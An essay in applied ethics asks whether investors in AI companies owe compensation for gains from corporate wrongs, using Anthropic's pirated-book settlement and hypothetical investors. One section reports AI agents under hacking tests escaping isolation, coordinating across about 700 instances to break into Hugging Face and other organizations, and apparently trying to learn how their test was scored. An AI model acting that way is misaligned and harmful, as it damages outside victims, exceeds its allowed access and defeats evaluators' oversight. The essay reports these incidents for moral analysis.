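Unterreiner, who wrote as a student at Oxford, thinks Pasternak's duty is too broad. He begins with the 2005 film *Thank You for Smoking*, in which a tobacco lobbyist accuses Ron Goode, an anti-smoking campaigner, of wanting a 15-year-old cancer patient to die so that Goode's organization will get a bigger budget. The accusation is absurd, but Goode does earn his living from the harm he opposes. In another example, newspapers that criticize an unjust president gain readers and advertising because of his injustices.

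Goode and the newspapers' executives benefit voluntarily. Unterreiner points out that Goode could have worked for an insurance company. Yet it would be strange to ask him to hand over much of his salary, and stranger still to fine him as well. Unterreiner concludes that choosing to benefit is wrongful only if the person also intends to use the injustice mainly as a means to his own benefit. He proposes that voluntary beneficiaries' duties not to use the gains for themselves vary with why they acquired those gains.

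Unterreiner tests this with a second Goode, who does exactly the same work but keeps a private diary celebrating rising teenage deaths because they bring in donations, a pay rise and a holiday in Cancún. Unterreiner thinks the second Goode acts wrongly and owes something, and that the first doesn't. He accepts that this doesn't settle the amount, which could be anything from one cent to the whole salary.

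Unterreiner's explanation relies on the doctrine of double effect, the view that people may sometimes cause, as a side effect, a bad result that it would be wrong to aim at. In the standard example, one bomber kills 100 civilians to spread terror, and another kills the same number as a side effect of hitting a military depot. Supporters of the doctrine think only the second can be justified, and only if the target is important enough. Unterreiner treats personal profit from injustice as the bad result. The honest Goode accepts it as a side effect of fighting smoking, while the diarist aims at it.

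Unterreiner uses a case from the legal philosopher Victor Tadros to argue that intention can affect what someone owes. An attacker is about to cause a victim 12 units of harm, and a bystander can stop him only by first causing the victim 7 units. If the bystander does this to protect the victim, he owes nothing. If he does it out of spite, Unterreiner thinks he owes the victim compensation. But the victim is still 5 units better off than he would have been, so someone could condemn the spite but deny that the bystander owes compensation. Similarly, we may think the diarist is a dreadful person without thinking that he owes anybody more than the honest Goode does.

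If Unterreiner is right, many ordinary investors do nothing wrong. He discusses a film director whose patriotic film about terrorists becomes a hit because a real attack happens shortly before its release. The director wanted to make money from his film, not from the attack. An investor who buys AI shares because he expects businesses to pay for useful software is in a similar position, even if some of his profit later turns out to come from the company skipping tests. This defense isn't available to an investor who bought shares because he expected the company to skip those tests.

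This result seems broadly sensible, but it is too lenient on investors who don't ask questions. An investor who reads about safety and buys anyway may have to admit that he took the danger into account, while one who cares only about the share price, and never wonders why it is rising, can deny this.

Unterreiner's principle is also hard to apply to mixed motives. He says that duties vary in proportion to a person's reasons, and also that the person must aim *primarily* at his own enrichment to owe anything. Suppose an investor's motives are 60 per cent public-spirited and 40 per cent selfish, if motives can be measured that way. He might owe something if duties are proportional, but he owes nothing if selfish motives have to predominate.

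### Investors who want to make AI safer

Some AI investors resemble the honest Goode. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long warned that AI could endanger humanity, led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. An investor who shares his concerns could argue that careful owners are better than careless ones, because he could use his position to press for safety tests and his money might replace money from people who would never ask for them.

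Suppose an investor, Ingrid, buys a large stake in an AI company for these reasons, and the company later makes her $10 million richer by wronging people. Unterreiner would probably say that she acquired the gain permissibly, because she aimed at safety and the profit was a side effect. Unterreiner also reports that Butt takes a similar view of microfinance, the practice of making small loans to poor people. On this view, if two lenders offer identical terms, only one that seeks to gain from its borrowers' unjust poverty exploits them.

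But Ingrid's good reasons for buying the shares aren't good reasons for spending $10 million on a vineyard. Unterreiner holds that the wrong is using the gain for personal enrichment, not acquiring it. He gives the example of a corrupt lawyer who embezzles a dead mob boss's fortune and buys a mountain chalet. Leaving the theft aside, he says, the lawyer wouldn't have done wrong by taking the money if he had given it to an anti-corruption charity or another sufficiently good cause. Ingrid's case for keeping her gain is therefore weaker than her case for buying the shares, though Unterreiner allows that people who reduce an injustice may deserve some reward.

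His two tests can also conflict. If Ingrid buys the shares to make money for safety research, the profit is her means of doing good rather than a side effect. The version of double effect that Unterreiner quotes forbids producing a good result by means of a bad one, and he treats profit from injustice as the bad result. So the doctrine counts against her, even though he would approve of how she uses the money. He needs to say which test takes priority.

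In an earlier version of the argument, Unterreiner suggests in passing that people may benefit from an injustice if they do more to reduce it than they gain from it. Ingrid could keep her $10 million if her pressure on the directors had prevented $15 million of harm, but perhaps not if it had prevented only $2 million. Almost nobody could make this comparison reliably, and Ingrid has an obvious interest in overestimating her influence. Also, preventing harm to other people wouldn't repair Nadia's records.

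An investor's conduct is better evidence of her motives than what she says about them. If the company delays a model to test it, she should be pleased even if the share price falls. If the directors repeatedly ignore her, she should say so publicly or reconsider her investment. An investor who talks about safety but has never accepted a lower return for it looks less like the honest Goode.

Even a sincere safety investor may owe something. Unterreiner presents his principle as a supplement to the beneficiary principle, and he accepts that someone who holds the benefits of an injustice may have to compensate its victims whether or not she sought them. Ingrid's motives might spare her a penalty, but they don't alone cancel any debt she has to the victims. This concession creates a problem for his original example, because the cancer patient could then ask the honest Goode for money if the tobacco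 companies wouldn't pay. Unterreiner could reply that Goode earned his salary by working, and Goodin and Barry would let him keep what his own efforts produced. Ingrid can say this only about the part of her gain that came from her own work.

### When choosing a gain means helping to produce it

The more an investor's choice affects the company, the less we need the beneficiary principle to explain why she owes anything. Stefan's $5 million may have paid for the company's first staff and computers. If he knew that the founders planned to endanger people, he helped them do it, and he would be responsible even if he had lost every dollar. Ingrid may also have helped, since her reputation might have led other investors to trust the company.

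Ingrid could reply that the company would have raised the same money without her. If so, her investment made little difference to the danger. But it also made little difference to safety, so any claim that she improved safety would have to rest on what she did as a shareholder. The reply may be a good defence against the charge that she contributed, but it doesn't answer the claim that she benefited, because she still has the $10 million even if someone else would have made it in her place.

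Gains can also matter when investors contributed equally. Suppose Stefan and another investor, Lucia, each put $5 million into the company on the same day, with the same knowledge of its plans. Stefan sells his shares for $50 million before the company's system destroys Nadia's records. Lucia keeps hers and loses her $5 million. If only contribution counts, Nadia has no more reason to turn to Stefan than to Lucia, except that he is better able to pay. The beneficiary principle gives her another reason to ask Stefan first, because some of his $45 million profit may have come from the way the company treated her.

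Pasternak's duty not to benefit also applies differently to Stefan and Lucia, since Lucia ended up with no benefit. Goodin and Pasternak's argument seems to apply equally to both, because they acted on the same intention to profit. Perhaps both conclusions are right, since they may be equally to blame for how they invested, but only Stefan has a profit to give up.

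## Whether risky AI development is a wrong that investors benefit from

The imaginary case of Nadia's clinic assumes that the company wronged her and that its shareholders gained. With a real AI company, somebody has to show both. The beneficiary principle applies to an investor only if there was a wrong, the wrong had a victim, and part of the investor's gain came from it. AI companies have done some things whose victims we can name. But most people who call AI development dangerous are worried about a catastrophe that hasn't happened, and the principle is much harder to apply to that.

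### Seven million pirated books

Anthropic's use of pirated books is the easiest real case to judge. In early 2021, co-founder Ben Mann downloaded an online collection of 196,640 books he knew were unauthorized copies. That June he downloaded at least five million more copies from a pirate library, and in 2022 the company downloaded at least two million from another. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), Anthropic could have bought books from many places but preferred to steal them, to avoid what its chief executive called "legal/practice/business slog".

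Three authors sued Anthropic in August 2024. Judge William Alsup held that training Claude on books and scanning print books the company had bought were both fair use, meaning that copyright law allowed them without the copyright owners' permission. But he found that the company had no right to stock its permanent library with pirated copies.

A trial was due in December 2025 to decide what Anthropic owed for the piracy. Damages could have reached hundreds of billions of dollars, according to The Indian Express' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit*. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion instead, and another judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026. Under the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), the owners of each of the 482,460 works are to share about $3,000, less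 fees and costs. By April, owners had filed claims for 91.3 per cent of the works. The 350 valid opt-outs covered 1,802 works, and some of those owners are suing Anthropic separately.

Anthropic had not finished paying by late November. Class Counsel's *Status Report* (2026), which the authors' lawyers filed in September, records that the company still owed $450 million plus interest and that no class member had appealed in time. Two law firms did appeal, but *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ* (Berg, 2026) reports that they are contesting their exclusion from the lawyers' fees. The official website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, lists the first payments, about 70 per cent of each award, for the week of 23 November. Infobae's *Anthropic inicia el pago de USD 1.500 millones a escritores tras demanda* (2026) reports that the novelist Courtney Milan said hers had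 arrived, and gives early 2027 as the expected date for the rest.

There was a wrong, and we know who many of the victims are. The investors' gain is harder to measure. If each of the seven million copies would have cost $20, the piracy saved Anthropic $140 million, less than a tenth of what it agreed to pay in the settlement. But the piracy also saved time. Anthropic didn't hire someone to acquire books in bulk until February 2024, three years after the first download, and it had meanwhile concluded that books were the most cost-effective way to build a first-rate model. If those three years helped it to raise money and win customers, its early investors gained from the piracy itself. The settlement is a tenth of one per cent of the $1.5 trillion that Anthropic was worth at its offering price. If the early start accounts for more of the company's value than that, shareholders have gained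 from the piracy even after paying the settlement.

Tom and Helen probably didn't gain. They bought their shares more than a year after the settlement, so they paid for any value that the piracy had already created. The gain went to people who held shares while that value was growing.

The size of the gain also depends on which act was wrong. Andrea Bartz, one of the three authors, called the settlement a step toward accountability for "Big AI's breathtaking theft", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge approves Anthropic's $1.5-billion settlement with authors* (2026). Many authors object to the training as much as to the downloading, and a moral principle doesn't have to follow copyright law. Anthropic could have trained Claude without books, but would have had to spend more on writers, engineers and electricity. If training without permission was wrong, the money Anthropic saved by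 using books is a wrongful gain too, even for books it bought. If Alsup's ruling is right morally as well as legally, only the gain from pirating the copies counts.

On Butt's view, investors probably owe nothing to authors who receive the $3,000. If Anthropic had bought one new copy of a book, its author might have earned a few dollars in royalties. A second-hand copy, which Anthropic often bought later, would have earned her nothing. If the baseline is instead that Anthropic asked for a licence, she lost a licence fee. Nobody knows how large that fee would have been, because the company sent major publishers an email or two in 2024 and then let the conversations lapse.

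Goodin and Barry would still ask investors to give up any wrongful gain that the settlement hasn't taken. The settlement partly follows their approach. Anthropic doesn't get back money that owners fail to claim, which goes instead to other class members or, if that isn't practical, to a purpose the court approves.

Some victims may get nothing, because the settlement covers only books that were on the US copyright register by certain dates. The US District Court for the Northern District of California refused requests to add others, including those from the Italian publishers Newton Compton and TEA. Owners of excluded books keep whatever claims they have, but on Butt's view they would have to turn to Anthropic first. The investors' duty is mostly hypothetical as long as Anthropic can pay, which it can easily do after its share sale.

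### Break-ins by AI agents under test

The break-ins of 2026 had identifiable victims as well. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured tests going back to April. Anadolu Agency reported that a malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems.

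It is debatable whether an AI agent can do moral wrong, but the company that develops it certainly can. A zoo that leaves a gate open wrongs the visitors its lion injures, though the lion is not to blame. If OpenAI or Anthropic failed to take reasonable care in testing systems that could hack, that company wronged the organizations its systems broke into.

Investors gained nothing from the break-ins themselves. METR thought the agents' main aim at Hugging Face was to work out how the test was scored, information worth nothing to OpenAI's shareholders. Afterwards OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Rolfes treats failures of this kind as a growing operational risk, which can cost investors money through legal claims and tighter regulation.

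Investors could still have gained from the carelessness that led to the break-ins. Imagine two delivery drivers who each hit a cyclist. One was speeding to fit in extra deliveries, which earned his employer another $50 that day. The other forgot to look in his mirror, which would have taken no time. Both employers may have to pay compensation, but only the first made money from what its driver did wrong. Investors are like the first employer if proper isolation would have delayed the tests or cost a lot, and like the second if an engineer just got a setting wrong, as the word "misconfigured" suggests. Without knowing how much time or money better precautions would have taken, we can only guess whether investors gained anything from the carelessness.

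A critic might reply that AI companies test dangerous systems in a hurry because they are racing each other. That is a more serious charge, but it concerns how they develop AI in general. The break-ins then matter mainly as evidence that everyone is in danger, including people whose computers no agent has broken into.

### An argument from risk alone

Butt, Goodin and Barry wrote mostly about wrongs that had already cost somebody something. Extending the beneficiary principle to a catastrophe that hasn't happened requires a new argument, which might go like this:

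1. Exposing people to a grave and unjustified risk wrongs them, even if the harm never comes.
2. Some AI companies are exposing people to such a risk.
3. Part of what their investors gain depends on it.
4. Anyone who gains from a wrong owes something to the people it wronged.
5. So these investors owe something to the people exposed, who may include everyone alive.

The fourth premise is the beneficiary principle, which is no easier to defend here than in Omar's case. The first three premises need separate support.

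### Whether a risk can wrong someone it never harms

If a man points a revolver with one bullet in it at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger, he wrongs the stranger even if the chamber is empty. This suggests that imposing a risk can itself be a wrong. But we expose each other to smaller risks all the time, for example by driving to work, and most of them wrong nobody.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson tried to explain the difference in "Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance" (2003). He presumes that people have a right not to be put at risk by others. Taken strictly, this would forbid driving, so he allows an exception. Exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Drivers endanger one another, but each of them also gets to drive. Hansson requires that the system benefit each person exposed because,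 if total benefits only had to exceed total risks, a company could endanger a few people for the convenience of many.

Hansson's test helps answer the objection that the people exposed to AI risk also gain from AI. Gwen, the nurse with the index fund, may also use AI at work. An estimate in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) suggests that by the end of the year funds like hers will buy up to 30 per cent of the shares Anthropic offered, so many ordinary savers are both investors and people at risk. Joseph farms in a village without electricity. AI may eventually bring him a new medicine or better seed, but so far he has hardly benefited, and human extinction would kill him as surely as it would kill Gwen. By Hansson's test, the company has a much weaker excuse for endangering Joseph than for endangering Gwen.

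Even Gwen may not be getting a fair exchange. Her fund made her $752, and few people would accept a 1 per cent chance of death for $752 and some saved time at work. If the chance is one in ten million, she may think the gains are well worth the risk.

An AI company also can't simply set the benefits it provides against the danger, because most people agreed to neither. Butt imagines Girl Guides who tidy a public park without being asked and then request donations from the neighbours. He thinks there may be something wrong with refusing if you plainly benefited. But he also sees why people resent such requests, since advancing someone's interests without her consent can disrespect her right to run her own life. Butt's Guides did nothing dangerous, but if they had burned the rubbish on a dry, windy day, they could hardly tell the neighbours that a tidy park made up for the risk to their houses.

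The American legal scholar George Fletcher proposed a different test in "Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory" (1972), which is whether people impose similar risks on each other. Two pilots flying in the same area do, so if they collide, neither can recover damages from the other without showing negligence. A homeowner on the ground poses no comparable danger to the pilots, so if a plane falls on her house, she can recover damages even if the pilot was careful. AI companies are roughly in the pilot's position and Joseph in the homeowner's, since nothing he does on his farm could endanger them in return.

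But Fletcher's homeowner can recover damages because a plane has hit her house. Fletcher did not argue that the airline owes her compensation each time a plane flies over. His test shows that AI risk is one-sided, and it would support a claim by Joseph after an accident, but it doesn't show that anyone has already wronged him.

Even if the exposure wrongs Joseph, he hasn't lost anything, so on Butt's view no beneficiary owes him anything yet. A defender could say that danger is itself a loss, since someone who lives below an unstable dam may sleep badly and find that her house is worth less. Joseph has suffered neither of these losses, because he has never heard of Anthropic and his farm is worth what it was before.

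Goodin and Barry could still tell the investor to give up his gain. Whether a court would order this if there has been no loss is a separate question. But their rule for gains that may be wrongful doesn't apply directly, because it deals with doubt about what somebody has already done, whereas Joseph's complaint is about something that may happen to him.

### Whether the risk is justified

Most of the disagreement about AI companies is about whether the risk they are taking is justified. When an Anthropic researcher resigned in September 2026, he warned that the leading AI companies were "gambling with our lives", and a colleague put the chance of human extinction from AI above 10 per cent, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?*. With about eight billion people alive, a 10 per cent chance of extinction amounts to 800 million expected deaths, and it is hard to think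 of a product that would justify that. A cure for one common disease might justify a one-in-a-million chance, which amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, roughly the number of people who die on the world's roads in two or three days.

Nobody can measure which of these figures is closer to the truth. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, calls the probability and severity of AI risks indeterminate. The colleague's 10 per cent is an informed person's judgement, and other informed people give very different ones. Anthropic warned investors that AI could behave unpredictably and advance faster than the means of overseeing it, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). But this warning isn't a confession, because companies list every danger they can think of in a prospectus so that shareholders can't later sue them for not disclosing it.

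Anthropic's most natural defence is that somebody else would build the same systems with less care. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that its founders left OpenAI because they feared it was not on a path to develop AI safely. If having a careful company among the leaders makes its rivals more careful, Anthropic's withdrawal would increase the danger to Joseph. Anthropic may then not be wronging him, in which case its investors would have no wrongful gain to give up.

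This defence might be correct, but each company can make it about the others, and they can't all be the careful one. At most it gives Anthropic a reason to stay in the race, and it doesn't excuse every shortcut taken to stay ahead. Skipping a test is still wrong if it brings a model out three weeks sooner, adds to the danger and makes no rival more careful. The second premise is therefore easier to defend for particular shortcuts than for AI development as a whole. But then investors benefit from wrongdoing only through those shortcuts, which may account for only a small part of their profit.

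### Whether investors gain from the danger

Investors don't want a catastrophe, which would probably make their shares worthless. They may therefore seem to profit from useful software despite the risk rather than because of it.

Suppose, however, that a project has a 99 per cent chance of earning $100 billion and a 1 per cent chance of causing $20 trillion of damage. The expected profit is $99 billion and the expected damage is $200 billion. A company that had to pay or insure for all the damage would not go ahead. Its shareholders may well want it to, since they can lose only what they invested. Their profit then depends on other people bearing most of the risk, even though they hope nothing goes wrong. Anthropic's warning that it might not be able to insure against a catastrophic incident suggests that something like this is true of real AI companies, although nobody knows the figures.

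If the expected damage were only $50 billion, the company could insure itself fully and still expect to make $49 billion. If it didn't insure, its shareholders would gain only the unpaid premium from the risk. The argument doesn't show that the whole value of an AI company comes from endangering people, so it would be a mistake to treat all of Stefan's or Tom's profit as wrongful on this basis.

Extinction is a special case because nobody would own anything afterwards. An investor who cares only about money therefore has no reason to pay less for shares because of that risk, and can price them as if extinction were impossible. This makes a share price poor evidence that the danger is small.

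### Who could pay whom

Even if all the premises are true, the conclusion is hard to act on. If Tom divided his $48,330 among everyone alive, each person would get less than a thousandth of a cent. If all Anthropic's shareholders did the same with the company's full value at the offering price, each person would get less than $190. Joseph might welcome the money, but it would not reduce the danger he is in.

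No victims or investors would survive an extinction, so investors would have to carry out any duty to Joseph beforehand. He would not yet have lost anything, so paying him then would not be compensation. The payment would be closer to a price for endangering him, which he hasn't agreed to accept.

A catastrophe that killed a million people, by contrast, would leave survivors and bereaved families. The company would probably be bankrupt, but former shareholders like Tom would still have their profits. Tran argues that no single country could remedy such a catastrophe, so victims would have reason to look for other sources of money. But by then they would have suffered real losses, and if somebody had wronged them, the ordinary beneficiary principle would already apply. The argument from risk alone is therefore needed only before a catastrophe, when it is least clear what anyone is owed.

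### Grounds that need no wrong

An advocate who can't prove that AI companies are wronging people might look for a reason to hold investors responsible that doesn't depend on wrongdoing. In his 2014 paper, Butt suggests that we may have moral reasons to give up benefits that come from losses nobody wrongly caused. His examples are accidents of pure bad luck and harm from acts whose effects people didn't know about, perhaps including some early greenhouse gas emissions. If we regret that someone suffered such a loss, it may be wrong to keep what we gained from it, at least when the gain is obviously connected to the loss. He admits that this needs a different rationale from his main argument, and he thinks the reasons to give up benefits are weightier when someone wrongly caused the loss.

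Suppose the AI company had run every sensible test and its system had still destroyed Nadia's records. She might have a claim on shareholders under Butt's extension without having to prove that the company was careless. But the shareholders gained from selling software and would have made at least as much if her records had survived, so her loss and their gain lack the obvious connection that Butt has in mind.

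The connection is much clearer for a translator whose clients switch to the company's software. The fees that used to go to her now go to the company, so her loss is part of how its shareholders profit. If Butt's extension applies to anyone in the AI business, it seems to apply to her. Investors would then have some reason to pay every worker who loses a job to a better product, even though nobody did anything wrong. Some readers will welcome this, but others will see it as a reason to keep the principle tied to wrongdoing, since otherwise Omar would owe Ines compensation for the lightning strike if her customers came to him.

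The American legal scholar Gregory Keating offers a ground that suits accidents better. In "The Idea of Fairness in the Law of Enterprise Liability" (1997), he argues that when a business activity characteristically injures people, those who profit from it should bear the cost, even if reasonable care would not have prevented the injuries. It is unfair to leave the whole loss with one victim when the business can spread it among everyone who gains. The business pays the claims as an ordinary cost, so shareholders earn somewhat less and customers pay somewhat more.

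This is a great improvement for Nadia. She would not have to show that the company skipped its tests, and the company couldn't defend itself by saying that the risk was worth taking. Similarly, a dam's owners can owe money to a farmer whose land it floods even if the dam was well worth building. Whether victims get paid would no longer depend on whether AI companies are justified in going ahead.

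But advocates would also give something up, because Keating's argument, like Fletcher's, applies only after somebody has been hurt and so does nothing for Joseph today. It is directed at the business and affects shareholders mainly through the money the business pays out. If the company can't pay, one could argue that former shareholders who took their profits in time should contribute, but that goes further than Keating's case for enterprise liability and would be a large change to company law.

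Investors are also less distinctive here, because customers benefit too. A law firm that halves its research bill by using Claude profits from the same hazardous activity as Tom, and on Keating's view it should share the cost through higher prices. Tran discusses compensation funds that pool such costs, and notes that states often back private insurers for nuclear accidents. She also asks what would justify using public money to cover a private company's technological risks when the technology doesn't clearly provide a public good. Under a pooled fund, an investor might pay much less than his wrongful gain, and he would be one of many contributors who use or finance AI.

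Advocates could also no longer accuse the companies of doing something they should stop. A business that pays for its accidents under Keating's principle has met its duty and may continue. That seems right for a hazard like a dam, where people who lose land or records can go on with their lives once they are compensated. But compensation would not address the concern of someone who believes the companies are risking human extinction, because nobody would be left to receive the money.

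## How much of an investor's gain comes from the wrong

When an AI company's shares rise, good engineering and general excitement about AI usually explain much of the rise. If the company also wronged Nadia by skipping its safety tests, the beneficiary principle covers only the part of a shareholder's profit that comes from skipping them. To find that part, we need a view about what it means for money to come from a wrong, and a good deal of guesswork about share prices.

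### Sheltering from the smoke

A gain doesn't come from a wrong in the relevant sense just because it wouldn't have happened without the wrong. Goodin and Barry give an example much like that of the couple who met in a café during a bombing. Someone flies a plane into a building, and you shelter from the smoke in a bar, where you meet a future business partner and later make a fortune together. Goodin and Barry call this gain incidental to the wrong, because what the wrongdoer took from the victims has not passed to you, directly or indirectly. They would make people give up only gains that are essential to the wrong.

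This explanation fits theft and the case of Martin, who got the place at Harvard that Carl should have had. It is harder to apply to carelessness. The company saved money by skipping the tests, but it took nothing from Nadia that could pass to its shareholders. On a strict reading, Goodin and Barry's explanation would make the saving incidental, even though it is a very clear case of profiting from carelessness.

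A more useful criterion might be whether the gain comes from what makes the conduct wrong. The company owed people those tests, and its shareholders are richer by what the tests would have cost. The crash was wrong because it killed people, but your relationship doesn't depend on those deaths, since you and your partner would have got on just as well if a rainstorm had driven you into the bar. The same criterion would clear the shareholders of a firm that sells backup software, even if its sales double after other clinics hear what happened to Nadia's records.

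Butt limits his principle to people who gain or lose from the "automatic effects" of a wrong. He worries that a wrong affects some people, who then change what they buy and how they live, which affects others, and so on without end. The same problem arises when we ask how much a wrongdoer should pay, and he suggests that we can apply whatever answer we give there to the beneficiary principle.

Goodin and Barry also use the word "automatic", but they apply it to victims. They cite the philosopher George Sher, who argued in "Ancient Wrongs and Modern Rights" (1980) that a victim should bear some of a loss she could reasonably have avoided. Something similar seems true of gains. If skipping the tests adds $10,000 to Tom's profit and he spends it on a painting he later sells for $100,000, the other $90,000 comes more from his taste in paintings than from skipping the tests.

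Sher also thought that the more that has happened since a wrong, the less of the present situation is due to it. Suppose that skipping the tests let the company launch three weeks early and win a large customer. The first year's fees from that customer probably come from the wrong. If the customer is still paying in year five, it is probably because the software is good. But an early lead in AI might grow instead of fading if the company uses each model to help build the next.

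### Sandbu's burglar

An investor could object that profits from shares are never tied closely enough to a company's conduct to matter. Martin Sandbu, who writes on economics and business ethics, made this argument in a 2012 article comparing shareholders with bondholders, who lend companies money.

Sandbu imagines a skilled burglar, just out of jail, who can't afford lock picks, a crowbar or quiet shoes. You can lend him the money for three months at a good rate of interest, or give it to him in return for everything he steals, minus a reasonable salary. Most people would hold you partly responsible for the burglaries either way. Sandbu asks why, and whether the same reason applies to people who invest in listed companies.

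The reason might be that your money made the burglaries possible. Sandbu doubts that this applies to shareholders in a listed company, because there are so many investors that no single one makes a difference, and people who buy shares from other investors give the company no money. He adds that if responsibility depended on financing, people who bought newly issued BP shares decades ago would be more responsible for its 2010 oil spill than the people who owned BP when it happened.

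Investors might be responsible for what a company does because they stand to benefit from it. Sandbu objects that investors can trade their shares and bonds. Many buy from other investors and plan to sell to other investors, so what they make depends on market prices and not directly on anything the company pays out. He accepts that prices depend partly on a company's profits, and so on what it does. But he thinks this kind of benefit is too indirect, because it would also cover people who have no connection with the company. Someone who sells insurance against a company's default gains and loses much as a lender does, and Sandbu finds it absurd to hold the insurer equally responsible for what the company does. In a note, he observes that an investor in burglar alarms also does better when there are more burglaries.

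A defender might answer that only investors in the company have a legal claim on its money. Sandbu replies that the legal relationship would then explain their responsibility, and the benefit would no longer matter.

Sandbu concludes that only complicity can make investors responsible to any meaningful extent. To show this, he changes the story so that the burglar sells thousands of tradable slips of paper, each promising a share of the loot. You buy one for a cent from an earlier holder because you think a police crackdown has made it too cheap, and you hope to profit by reselling it. You haven't helped the burglar, but Sandbu still suspects that you are complicit in the burglaries, because the burglar is acting partly on your behalf.

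Sandbu thinks shareholders are in that position. A company's founders authorize its managers to act for them, and anyone who buys shares takes over the founders' role. Shareholders needn't know what the managers will do, just as a husband who lets his wife choose their holiday is committed to going wherever she picks. Bondholders have only a contract with the company, so he thinks they bear less responsibility.

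### What the burglar leaves open

The objection about trading is weaker than it seems. In Butt's island example, one farmer's harvest doubled after a neighbour diverted a river. If she had sold her farm the next day for twice its old price, the money would have come from the buyer, but she would still have gained from the diversion. A shareholder who sells at a high price is in the same position, because the buyer is paying her now for a share of the profits the company is expected to make.

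People who only bet on the price are harder to judge. Suppose Priya owns no shares but holds an option, a contract that lets her buy some at a fixed price. She makes $1 million when the price rises because the company skipped its tests. The beneficiary principle concerns whether she should keep the $1 million, not whether she is to blame. Blaming her would be absurd, as Sandbu says about the insurer. She has no connection with the company, but Omar had none with the arsonist either.

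Sandbu deliberately uses "responsibility" in a broad sense that covers blame, duties to prevent wrongs and duties to compensate for them. This weakens his argument, because an investor may need a close connection with a company to share the blame for its conduct but only a looser one to owe compensation. The philosopher Christopher Kutz, known for his work on complicity, made a similar criticism of an earlier version of the argument. He suggested that in cases like climate change the question is who should bear the costs, which takes less to establish than who is to blame. Sandbu answered that companies also do things for which they deserve blame, and that investors still have to decide what they ought to do. Both points are fair, but neither shows that Priya may keep her money.

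There is still a practical reason to treat shares differently from options. Skipping the tests can make a company's shareholders richer as a group, but not option traders, because every dollar Priya makes on her option is lost by whoever sold it to her. It therefore seems sensible to look for wrongful gains among shareholders first.

Complicity, unlike benefit, can explain why a shareholder who lost everything might share the blame. But it fits some shareholders badly. If the company skipped its tests a year before Tom bought his shares, it wasn't acting for him, so he is complicit only if buyers inherit responsibility for the past along with the shares. Tom also has almost no say in what a company like Anthropic does, and Sandbu accepts that powerlessness can reduce responsibility.

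The authority that shareholders give managers has limits too. Sandbu quotes the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who thought that people who limit what a representative may do are answerable only for what they authorized. If a company has promised its shareholders that it will test every model, managers who skip the tests exceed their authority.

Complicity also doesn't determine how much an investor should pay. Stefan and Lucia would be equally complicit in anything the company did while both held shares, though only Stefan made money. Sandbu gives good reasons to doubt that profiting from a share price makes an investor a party to a company's wrongs, but he doesn't show that the investor is entitled to the profit.

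### Two investors and $15 million

In a hypothetical case, investor A buys all the shares in a small AI company for $10 million and later sells them to investor B for $50 million. The shares are now worth $60 million. If the company had taken proper care from the start, they would be worth only $45 million, so its carelessness has added $15 million to their value.

To divide the $15 million between A and B, we need to know how much of it was already in the price when they traded. Suppose $12 million was, because investors had noticed how quickly the company was releasing models. If the company had taken proper care, A would have sold the shares for $38 million, and B would have made $7 million on them instead of $10 million.

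| Investor | Actual profit | Profit with proper care | Wrongful gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $40 million | $28 million | $12 million |
| B | $10 million | $7 million | $3 million |

If there is only a 40 per cent chance that the conduct was wrong, Goodin and Barry's rule for uncertain gains reduces these amounts in proportion:

A: 0.40 × $12 million = $4.8 million

B: 0.40 × $3 million = $1.2 million

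A and B would give up these amounts if benefiting creates a duty at all. They might owe nothing under Barry and Wiens's criterion, which depends on whether keeping a gain sustains the harm.

Selling the shares doesn't end A's duty, even if she sells because she disapproves of the company. A seller keeps any gain that the wrongdoing has already added to the share price, and A's gain is four times as large as B's. An investor who sold before the carelessness began, and before anyone expected it, would have no wrongful gain.

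B owns the company now, but she paid for most of the extra value when she bought the shares, and she may even have lost by the wrong. Suppose buyers were overexcited when A sold, and $18 million of the price was due to the company's carelessness. With proper care, B would have paid $32 million for shares now worth $45 million, a gain of $13 million. She actually gained $10 million, so the wrong cost her $3 million.

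Suppose, with the original figures, that investigators reveal what the company did, customers leave, and the shares fall from $60 million to $40 million. They are now worth $5 million less than they would have been with proper care. A still has her $12 million, so the current price alone doesn't show whether any investor gained from the wrong. B has lost $10 million instead of making $7 million, which leaves her $17 million worse off.

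Something similar happens if the company pays its victims $15 million in compensation and its shares fall to $45 million, which is what they would have been worth with proper care. The company seems to have given up its whole wrongful gain, but B has lost $5 million on her shares while A keeps $12 million. B might then have a claim against A, much as Barry and Wiens thought a thief's innocent friend might owe the government if it had compensated the victim. People who bought Anthropic shares privately after it downloaded the pirated books, but before anyone expected a large settlement, were roughly in B's position.

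In practice, nobody can observe the $45 million or the $12 million. An analyst could compare the company with a more careful rival, or measure how much its shares rose when it announced an early release. But the rival will differ in other ways, and the shares may have risen because the model was good. If the analyst can only narrow the shares' value with proper care to between $40 million and $55 million, the wrongful gain could be anything from $5 million to $20 million.

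### Careful alone or careful together

The figure of $45 million also depends on what the company's rivals would have done. It holds if only this company had taken proper care, and so had released its models after many customers had already chosen rivals. If every company had taken the same care, all would have released their models later, and this one might have kept its market position. If its shares would then be worth $57 million, the wrongful gain falls from $15 million to $3 million. If four-fifths of that was in the sale price, as before, A's part is $2.4 million and B's is $600,000.

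Shareholders might even have done better if the whole industry had been careful, because companies might have spent less on racing each other and more people might have trusted their products. If the shares would have been worth $62 million with such care, nobody gained from the industry's carelessness, except perhaps an investor who sold at the right time.

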